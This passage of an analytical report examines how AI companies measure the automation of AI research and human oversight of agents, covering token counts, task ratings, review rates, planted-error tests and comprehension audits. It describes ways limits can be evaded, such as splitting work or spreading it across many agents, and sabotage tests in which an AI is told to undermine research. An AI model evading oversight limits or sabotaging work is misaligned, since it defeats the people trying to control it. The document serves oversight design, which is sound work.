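OpenAI used Epoch AI's phases to sort the tokens of the coding agents in its research organisation. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, but technical help and monitoring of runs have since grown notably. High-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of the agents' output. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

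The small share of planning tokens is consistent with that description but is weak evidence for it, because an important decision can take few words. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens of code to compare two training methods, then 100 tokens recommending that the team drop one of them. If the researcher accepts this without looking at the results, the AI has effectively made the decision, but planning accounts for only 0.1% of its tokens. If the agent also writes 50,000 tokens about possible future projects, which the researcher ignores, planning rises to a third of the tokens even though the AI has made no further decisions.

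As in the refund example, counting tokens also leaves out everything people decide, so the planning share would be the same however much or little time researchers spent choosing experiments.

Rapid growth makes the share even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median output-token use in the research department in June 2026 was 56 times its November 2025 level. With that much growth, planning's share of tokens could fall from 2% to 1% while the number of tokens used for planning rose 28-fold.

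A drop in how often people do a task is better evidence than a token count that some work has moved to AI. OpenAI found that researchers were posting less in one of its main internal channels for asking other teams for technical support, and it knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. One team has stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions.

Anthropic has tried to test research judgement more directly by asking its models for the next step at 129 moments in real research sessions when a person took a poor detour. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the person had in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for a model from six months earlier. The test counts decisions, which is an improvement on counting tokens. But Anthropic chose only moments when people had gone wrong,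 so the result can't show whether the model's judgement is better than theirs overall. The test also measures capability rather than how much of the research AI did, since the researchers had already made these decisions themselves.

### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public follow three things: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to measure the first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Park's Korean summary of Anthropic's figures, *Anthropic, 내부의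 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), adds that none of the work was fully autonomous.

AI's share is therefore 0%, 26% or more than 90%, depending on the rating at which work starts to count. More than 64% of the work must have been rated exactly 3, and much of it could move to 4 if the rater interpreted "most of the task" slightly more generously. The rater is an AI model. Park notes that to verify the results, outsiders would need a common method and a check of that model by a third party or another company's model.

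The 26% also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If Claude led 26 of 100 equally weighted tasks, and those tasks took half as long as the others, they would account for 15% of the time. If they took twice as long, they would account for 41%. Two companies that both reported 26% could therefore have delegated very different amounts of work.

On Epoch AI's scale, Claude can lead a task, such as monitoring a training run, without directing the research. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the concern behind the measure as a shift towards AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But if the "Decide" phase made up 10% of the work, taking over every choice of what to research would raise Claude's share by only ten percentage points. Taking over an equal amount of routine programming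 would raise it just as much. A separate figure for each phase would show which kind of work Claude had taken over.

Park's summary includes evidence that AI's role varies between kinds of research. In one week of July 2026, safety research accounted for 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, but 12% of the computing power used for AI-led research. If both figures use the same definition of safety research, the AI-led share of computing power was twice as high in safety research as in AI research overall.

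At level 4, people are supposed to supervise the work and approve the result. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose auditing how well researchers understand AI's contributions, point out that the definition doesn't require that understanding. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One remark doesn't establish how common this is, but it shows that a task can be rated level 4 even if people check very little of the work.

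Automated monitoring doesn't settle the question either, because monitors can cover every action without a person reviewing them all. According to Park, monitors covered 100% of the agents' actions on Anthropic's systems in August, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the most heavily used internal platform alone. Researchers presumably also check some of their own agents' work, so the 50 cases may be only part of the human review.

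### The companies' figures side by side

The published figures count code, research work, running time and interventions:

| Company | Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code | Code added to the company's codebase |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Claude led 26% of research work | Work of which AI does most, under supervision |
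| Anthropic | August 2026 | 6 agent hours per employee hour | Running time of interactive agents |
| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Running time in the research organisation |
| OpenAI | Six months before its September 2026 report | People intervened in over half of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Tasks with at least one intervention |
| Google DeepMind | October 2026 | About 88% of code changes needed a human | Changes that a person steered or contributed to |

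The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which adds that Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The share depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders put it at more than 90% if scripts and experimental code are included, The Decoder reports. Much of that extra code may be short-lived, so the merged-code figure is a better measure of who wrote the company's lasting software.

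Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do. If a researcher describes a change in two sentences and Claude writes 500 lines, all 500 count as Claude's, just as they would if Claude had chosen the change itself.

Running time has a different weakness because it includes discarded work. OpenAI defines an agent-workday as eight hours of agent running time, so a researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each uses 3.1 agent-workdays. If all four agents try the same job and the researcher keeps only the best result, the total is still 3.1.

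Anthropic's ratio of 6 to 1 and OpenAI's of 3.1 to 1 cover different groups of staff and different uses of agents, so they don't show that Anthropic has delegated twice as much. The first compares interactive agents' hours with employees' hours across the company. The second covers OpenAI's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and most of their use of coding agents. The trend within one company is easier to interpret. At OpenAI, total agent running time was less than total human working time until June 2026 and more than three times as much by mid-August.

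OpenAI's intervention rate is more informative about control, because it shows that people often had to steer the agents even on tasks that succeeded. OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a person, so a shift towards harder tasks affects the rate less. But its classifier can judge success only when it has evidence of the outcome, and the published rate excludes failed tasks. Suppose people intervene in 50 of 100 tasks, and 40 of those 50 succeed, as do 30 of the other 50. The intervention rate is then 57% for successful tasks but 50% for all tasks.

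An intervention also counts the same whether a researcher corrects a file name or changes the purpose of the experiment. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest published proxy for whether people understand the work, but note that someone who doesn't understand the code can still intervene when a program fails. If nobody intervenes, the agent may have needed no help, or nobody may have been watching.

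The Google DeepMind figure, that 88% of changes needed steering or a contribution from a person, comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). About 12% of changes needed neither. The 88% counts a change the same way whether a person wrote half of it or gave a single instruction. It is compatible with the report by Bodkin and colleagues that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, because a change that a person steers and AI writes counts towards both figures.

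One researcher's hypothetical week could produce figures much like all of these. The researcher works 40 hours on ten tasks of equal weight and decides which experiments to run.

| What an observer counts | Record for the week | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of merged code | Agents write 850 of 1,000 | 85% by AI |
| Tasks AI leads | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Tasks on which AI at least collaborates | 9 of 10 | 90% |
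| Running time | 240 agent hours, 40 human hours | 6 to 1 |
| Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Choices of experiment made by AI | 0 of 4 | 0% |

If the researcher let the agents choose the experiments the following week, only the last row would have to change.

### From shares to speed

Even when AI does a large share of the work, research doesn't necessarily speed up by the same amount. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI cuts that time by 80%. The same work now takes 68% of a week, so the researcher is about 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI says more generally that as automation advances, the work AI can't yet do takes up more of researchers' effort and increasingly limits the pace of research. A shortage of computing power can also hold research back, however quickly agents write code.

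Counting lines of code can therefore exaggerate progress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

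Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and also interviewed employees. The two estimates have different baselines. Suppose research moved at a pace of 100 a year ago and moves at 200 now, but would move at 120 without AI. It is then twice as fast as a year ago and about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

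Outsiders can check only part of METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

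### METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had relied much more on staff opinion. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

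METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey, including its small sample. If one in ten employees believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would still have a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of including none of them.

The answer options were a more serious problem. The lowest probability on offer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought replacement almost impossible had to give the same answer as someone who put the chance at 49%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen that answer, the result wouldn't have shown that they considered the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

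METR also objected to the survey's framing, which it thought could lead employees to understate what the model could do. The title referred to "ASL 4", a level in Anthropic's safety rules, and the introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Five employees initially gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but warned that contacting only the people whose answers implied higher risk could bias the results. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting that missing answer, more than 6% of the small sample,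 as a no.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this largely on evidence from outside the Risk Report, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a whole field of research.

A larger survey solves only some of these problems, because asking more people doesn't remove the error if most of them err in the same direction. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower, and cited METR's finding that software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

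METR also objected to the Risk Report's overall argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR warned that AI could make progress much faster and increase the risks even without full automation, for example if it did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

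## Building a measure that overseers can follow over time

METR's warning applies to any single measure of automation. A count of fully automated research programmes, for example, could stay at zero while AI took over nearly all the work. An overseer, such as a regulator, company board or outside auditor, would notice the change sooner by tracking particular decisions and recording them the same way each time.

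*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics for AI companies. Four of them concern who makes decisions and how well people check AI's work. Sensitivity here means how much the figures could reveal about a company's strategy, security or failings.

| Metric | What the company records | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
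|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time | Time spent on research, on directing AI and on reviewing its work | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects by level of review | Faults in AI's output, grouped by how people reviewed it | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and with what approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

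A retailer could keep the same four records. Turning them into a series that an overseer can follow takes six steps.

### Step 1: list the decisions that matter

The list should include any decision whose delegation would matter, judged by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, rates an internal, correctable error as low in consequence and one with legal, financial, safety or reputational effects as high. It also rates how well AI has done the task so far. That rating is useful for deciding what to delegate, but it should not determine what is on this list, because the list would then change every time AI improved.

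The retailer might list five decisions:

- setting the refund policy;
- setting the limit below which AI decides alone;
- deciding claims under $50;
- deciding claims of $50 or more;
- barring a customer from future refunds.

The retailer hardly ever bars anyone, but a ban may be hard for a customer to reverse. Each type of decision needs its own line in the report, since a rare one would be hard to notice in a total of 1,000 claims. Chan and colleagues describe the same danger in AI research. If AI took over the last activity that depended on people, such as setting the direction of research, progress could speed up dramatically while their metrics barely changed.

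The boundaries between the lines also have to stay fixed. Suppose the retailer raises the AI system's limit from $50 to $100. If the report's categories move with the limit, the report will still show AI deciding every claim below the limit and none above it. If the boundary stays at $50, the report will show AI's share of claims above $50 rising from zero.

### Step 2: record what AI may do without approval

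For each decision on the list, the organisation records whether AI may make it alone, only with approval, or not at all. For AI companies, Chan and colleagues suggest covering actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. Any company that runs AI agents has to settle these permissions anyway, so most of the extra work is writing them down. Each entry needs a date because a company can change a permission quickly.

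A permission list has three weaknesses, according to Chan and colleagues. Managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests with little thought, so the list may not match what happens in practice. The listed actions must be specific enough to mean something but general enough to compare between companies. The list doesn't account for reliability, even though a system that makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions needs less supervision than one that makes one in 20.

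### Step 3: record who decided and how long review took

Chan and colleagues would survey researchers each time they make a high-stakes decision, perhaps as part of the existing sign-off for a training run. The survey has separate boxes for different kinds of AI involvement: supplying the options, analysing data, drafting the documents, making a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and raising a risk that changed the outcome. It also covers how people oversaw the AI. This is much better than a single yes-or-no question, which would not distinguish an AI system that supplied every option from one that only formatted the memo.

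The answers are still subjective, and Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Where software handles the decision, as with refunds, a log is more reliable and can store the AI's recommendation, the employee's answer and which files the employee opened. Without such a log, overseers can use a classifier to attribute decisions afterwards, as Anthropic did for its coding sessions, though with less certainty.

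Long conversations are harder to record because a consultant who develops a strategy with AI over 40 messages may never reach a clear moment of decision. Bara suggests that the consultant stop every 25 to 30 minutes and state, without AI's help, what they have decided and why. The consultant would also note each change of direction they adopted from the AI. Bara calls these interim measures, but an overseer could count what the notes record.

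Chan and colleagues propose measuring review time with software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. They would regard a shift in researchers' time from doing research to directing AI and reviewing its work as strong evidence of automation. But the software can't detect thinking away from the screen or how hard someone is concentrating, and researchers' time can also shift because the company's priorities have changed.

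Whether review appears steady or declining also depends on the unit used to measure it. Bodkin and colleagues analysed open-source AI projects on GitHub, where programmers submit changes as *pull requests* for others to check. Among pull requests with no detected AI use, about 80% received a human review in both early 2024 and mid-2026, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half over the same period.

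Bodkin and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of reduced attention, but some of it may reflect reviewers writing about as many comments as before on far more code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code by the end. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would have dropped to about 35% of its original level. It actually dropped to 46% for these pull requests and 36% for those with signs of AI use.

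### Step 4: plant known errors

The most direct way to test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes is to put known errors into the AI's work and count how many the reviewer catches. The retailer could insert claims with wrong recommendations among the real ones, and block payment on any of these that an employee approves.

Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong, show why this is worth doing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct,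 but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Training in AI doesn't necessarily protect people from bad AI advice either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given sound advice.

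*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish fast. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. But the mammogram study also used experts on a realistic task, and it found a large effect. An organisation therefore can't rely on published catch rates and has to test its own reviewers.

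The catch rate depends on which errors the organisation plants. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experienced teachers checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos, with 26 false scores planted among them. The teachers knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the false scores and 10% of the sound ones. They caught 29% of the errors two points out on a five-point scale, and 55% of those four points out. An organisation could raise its catch rate just by planting bigger errors, so it should keep the same mix of errors from one test to the next.

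That mix should resemble the mistakes AI really makes. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) based its four types of planted error on errors its researchers had seen from language models. The mix should also include omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In a refund case, the AI might leave the customer's request for a replacement out of the case file.

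Dong and colleagues' design also suggests a way to protect reviewers. The teachers scored each video themselves before they saw the AI's score. When they revised a rating after seeing a false score, only 17% of the revisions moved towards the error. Rating videos is very different from reading mammograms, so this doesn't prove that deciding first makes people resistant to bad advice. But having reviewers decide first is easy to try, and it gives the overseer an independent human decision to compare with the AI's.

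Besides planted errors, the measure needs a record of real ones. Chan and colleagues propose that companies take a random sample of AI output and record how people reviewed it, whether AI helped with the review, what defects they found, when they found them and how serious the defects were. They consider this the most laborious of the four metrics. People can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, much output is partly human and partly AI, and companies may differ on how thorough a check must be to count as a review.

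A fall in recorded defects can also mean either that the AI has improved or that the checking has got worse. The planted errors help distinguish the two. If the number of real defects recorded halves while reviewers still catch the same share of planted errors, the AI has probably improved. If that share also halves, the reviewers are probably missing more.

### Step 5: link the old list to the new one

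Even a carefully kept list eventually needs changing. When it changes, the organisation should classify one period under both the old and new versions, so that overseers don't mistake the change of list for a change in authority.

Suppose the retailer's list doesn't cover requests for replacements, which employees have always decided. In July the retailer adds these requests to the list and also starts letting the AI system decide half of them.

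| Month and list | Decisions by AI | All decisions | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, old list | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| June, new list | 900 | 1,100 | 82% |
| July, new list | 950 | 1,100 | 86% |

Without the middle row, AI's share would seem to have fallen from 90% to 86%, even though AI gained 50 decisions. The overlap should be an ordinary month, since a list that gives similar results in June might not after Christmas.

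### Step 6: report the extremes

Anthropic acknowledges that reassuring averages can hide the deployments where AI has the most autonomy and the most is at risk. A retailer could track extremes such as the most money its AI system paid one customer, the longest period in which nobody reviewed the system's decisions, and the lowest catch rate of any reviewer. But a maximum tends to rise with volume. A retailer with 100,000 claims will have a more extreme worst case than one with 1,000, even if both use the same system in the same way. Adding a rate with a fixed threshold, such as the number of customers per thousand who received over $200 without a person's approval, makes a trend easier to follow.

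### A one-page report for arrangement B

The next table reports a month of arrangement B, with the AI system also recommending a decision on each of the larger claims.

| Item | Result for the month |
|---|---|
| Decision list | Same version as last month |
| What AI may decide alone | Claims under $50 |
| Refund policy and AI's limit | Set by managers; no changes |
| Claims under $50 | AI decided 900 of 900, worth $18,000 |
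| Claims of $50 or more | Employees decided 100 of 100, worth $40,000, and followed the AI's advice on 98 |
| Customers barred | None; only managers may do this |
| Median review time, larger claims | 1 minute (5 minutes before AI) |
| Planted errors | Employees caught 5 of 20 |
| Most paid to one customer without approval | $392, in eight payments |

The AI system's formal share is 90% of the claim decisions and 31% of the money. The planted errors suggest that its real share is higher. If employees catch an error whenever they look into a claim and miss it whenever they don't, they are looking into about a quarter of the larger claims. The AI system then has real authority over the other 75 larger claims, which raises its share to 97.5% of the decisions and 83% of the money.

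The test also gives a rough estimate of how many bad recommendations employees approve. They rejected two of the real recommendations. If they notice only one bad recommendation in four, there were probably about eight bad ones, and they approved the other six. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones.

Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. For a result of 5 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 49%, which puts the AI system's real share of the money between 66% and 94%. A change to 8 out of 20 the next month could easily be due to chance. If the rate stays the same over four months, giving 20 out of 80, the interval narrows to 16% to 36%.

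Planting more errors each month would give an answer sooner but would change the behavior being measured. With 20 planted claims among 100 real ones, one file in six is a test. Employees who know that will probably read more carefully than they would if mistakes were rare. Planting five claims a month and reporting the results over a year would be closer to normal conditions.

### How the units compare

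The retailer's report uses decisions, permissions, review time and planted errors. The following table compares the first three with other common units.

| Unit | Unchanged by splitting? | Observable? | Sensitive to stakes? | Comparable across organisations? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Only if the weights add up | Partly; someone must classify the work | No | Yes, with a shared list | No |
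| Tool calls | No | Yes | Only if labelled | No | No |
| Turn length | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tokens | Mostly | Yes, for AI's work only | No | Partly | No |
| Human review time | Mostly | Partly | Only if reported by type of decision | Partly | No |
| Permissions | Only if limits apply to totals | Yes, on paper | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Decisions on a fixed list | Yes, if each result counts once | Partly | Yes, if reported in bands | Partly | Partly |

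The units that software records automatically, such as tool calls, turns and tokens, are mostly the ones that reveal least about authority. They are easy to log because they describe what the machine did. Recording permissions and decisions takes more work because someone has to specify what matters.

Organisations are difficult to compare, whichever unit is used. A shared list of tasks such as O\*NET helps, but a hospital and a retailer have few important decisions in common. Even two AI companies might define their categories differently, which Chan and colleagues list as a limitation of their proposal. An overseer can usually learn more from tracking one organisation over time than from ranking several.

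### Deciding in advance what will trigger action

Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody knows what value of a metric like Chan and colleagues' would mean automation had gone too far. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on automated research without saying what level would make them stop or slow down. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their own metrics lag behind events, so there may be little time to act once a worrying trend appears.

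Bodkin and colleagues' alternative is the *comprehension audit*, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to find out whether they understand it. The unit is a *contribution*, which they define by its purpose and effect and not by its size. One contribution might be a new training method or a finished experiment, whether it took a single change to the code or hundreds of AI agents working at once. The audit has four main stages:

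1. **Selection.** The auditors choose contributions, some at random and others because of warning signs such as very little human review.
2. **Questioning.** At short notice, the contributors attend a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, like the oral examination of a thesis. They may use AI to find documents but not to answer.
3. **Grading.** Someone on the team must understand each important aspect, including the design, how the code behaves and why they made the main choices. Nobody has to explain what happens inside the AI model itself, which the whole field understands poorly.
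4. **Consequences.** After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the contribution until the team can show that it understands it. Repeated failures can cost the responsible unit its permission to release anything.

The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is:

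chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Auditors would therefore find a widespread loss of understanding quickly but could easily miss its early stages.

No AI company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. The audits also test whether people understand the work, not who made the decisions. A researcher could explain an experiment perfectly even if AI chose it, designed it and decided to act on the result. That explanation is valuable to an overseer who wants to know whether people could still object, but the overseer also needs a separate record of who decided.

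Their criticism of metrics without limits is fair, and it applies to the retailer's report too. The retailer could decide beforehand that if employees catch fewer than half of the planted errors, it will lower the AI system's limit or give employees more time. This rule would cause some false alarms, because employees who normally catch 60% of errors would by chance catch fewer than ten out of 20 in about one month in eight. If the retailer acted only after two bad months in a row, false alarms would fall to about one pair of months in 60. Bara has a similar rule for work teams, which removes some of an AI system's autonomy after two consecutive periods with too many errors, or immediately after a critical error.

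### Splitting work to stay under a limit

Once a limit has consequences, people have a reason to arrange the work to avoid it, as employers can under some of the laws on automated decisions. Suppose an AI agent may start experiments that cost up to $10,000 without approval. A team that wants to run a $60,000 experiment could describe it as six $10,000 experiments. Similarly, a customer who learns that the retailer pays claims under $50 immediately could split a $147 claim into three $49 claims.

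The most reliable remedy is to apply the limit to the total for one purpose or person over a fixed period. If the retailer's limit were $50 per customer per month, the AI system could have made only the first of the eight payments that came to $392. An overseer can also look for amounts that cluster just below a limit. If claims between $45 and $50 rise from 3% to 12% of all claims after the retailer introduces its $50 limit, somebody is probably splitting larger claims.

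Spreading work over many agents creates the same problem, even when no one intends it. Suppose the retailer caps its AI system at $1,000 in refunds a day and later replaces it with ten agents, each with the same cap. No agent has more authority than the old system had, but together they can pay out $10,000 a day. The cap should cover all ten agents combined, and every record should include the original claim number so that an overseer can group the records for each claim.

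Bara's framework doesn't cover chains of agents, but Bara expects each agent would need its own autonomy rating relative to a human supervisor, which would keep a named person responsible. Separate ratings could still understate the autonomy of the whole chain, as happened with ExxonMobil's component agents. Bodkin and colleagues avoid this by treating everything that serves one purpose as a single contribution. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it. Their auditors also choose which contributions to examine, so a team can't escape scrutiny by filing its work in smaller pieces.

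### Confidentiality and cost

The records most useful to an overseer are often the ones companies least want to publish. A list of high-stakes decisions can reveal a company's strategy, and a permission list can reveal its weak points to an attacker. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some metrics, including the one on high-stakes decisions, confidentially to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. For permissions, a company might publicly disclose only whether AI can change production code without approval.

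Industry-wide figures keep each company's data confidential but hide the extremes. Suppose AI makes 2% of the high-stakes decisions at five companies and 50% at a sixth. If each company makes the same number of these decisions, the industry average is 10%, which is not close to the figure for any of them. A government that receives each company's figure could publish the highest one without naming the company.

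Confidential figures are also hard to verify, and a company might understate its automation for fear of regulation. Chan and colleagues recommend that independent organisations corroborate the results or collect some of the data themselves. Employees also have privacy interests, especially if software classifies everything on their screens. Overseers could answer most of their questions from team totals, which don't show how any one person spends the day.

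The work involved varies widely. A permission list mostly requires documentation. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 comprehension audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or 1,000 hours in all, but only 150 hours of the AI company's staff time, apart from training the auditors and giving them access. For planted errors, an employee can invent a false refund claim in minutes, but an expert may need days to construct a believable error in research. Bara warns that a team under pressure may drop its checks on reviewers first, which is also when reviewers are most likely to be careless. An overseer can guard against this by reporting a skipped test as a result in its own right.

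### Whether people should approve every action

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to look at whether people can monitor AI effectively and step in when it matters. Anthropic sells AI agents and so benefits from fewer required approvals, but its argument has good support. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, and the mammogram study shows that a person's approval can provide little protection.

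A rule that required approval of every step could leave employees with less time for the decisions that matter. In arrangement B, the AI system carries out 7,800 steps a month. At 30 seconds per step, approving them all would take 65 hours, most of it spent approving order look-ups and record-keeping. Looking into all 100 of the larger claims for five minutes each would take just over eight hours.

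The argument is weaker for actions that nobody can undo. An employee watching the system can stop the next refund, but can't unsend an email to a customer. Irreversible tool calls were rare in Anthropic's sample, so requiring approval for those alone would interrupt agents far less than requiring it for every call. Anthropic notes that much of its evidence comes from programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

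Regulators who accept Anthropic's view still need to check whether people can actually step in. They could require a test like the one for planted errors. Chan and colleagues describe a version for AI companies, in which an AI system in a realistic but isolated environment is told to sabotage research, and the company measures how many attempts the safeguards detect. The retailer could have a copy of its system start approving duplicate claims and time how long employees take to notice. At 30 small claims a day, a three-day delay would mean up to 90 wrong decisions and about $1,800 in refunds.
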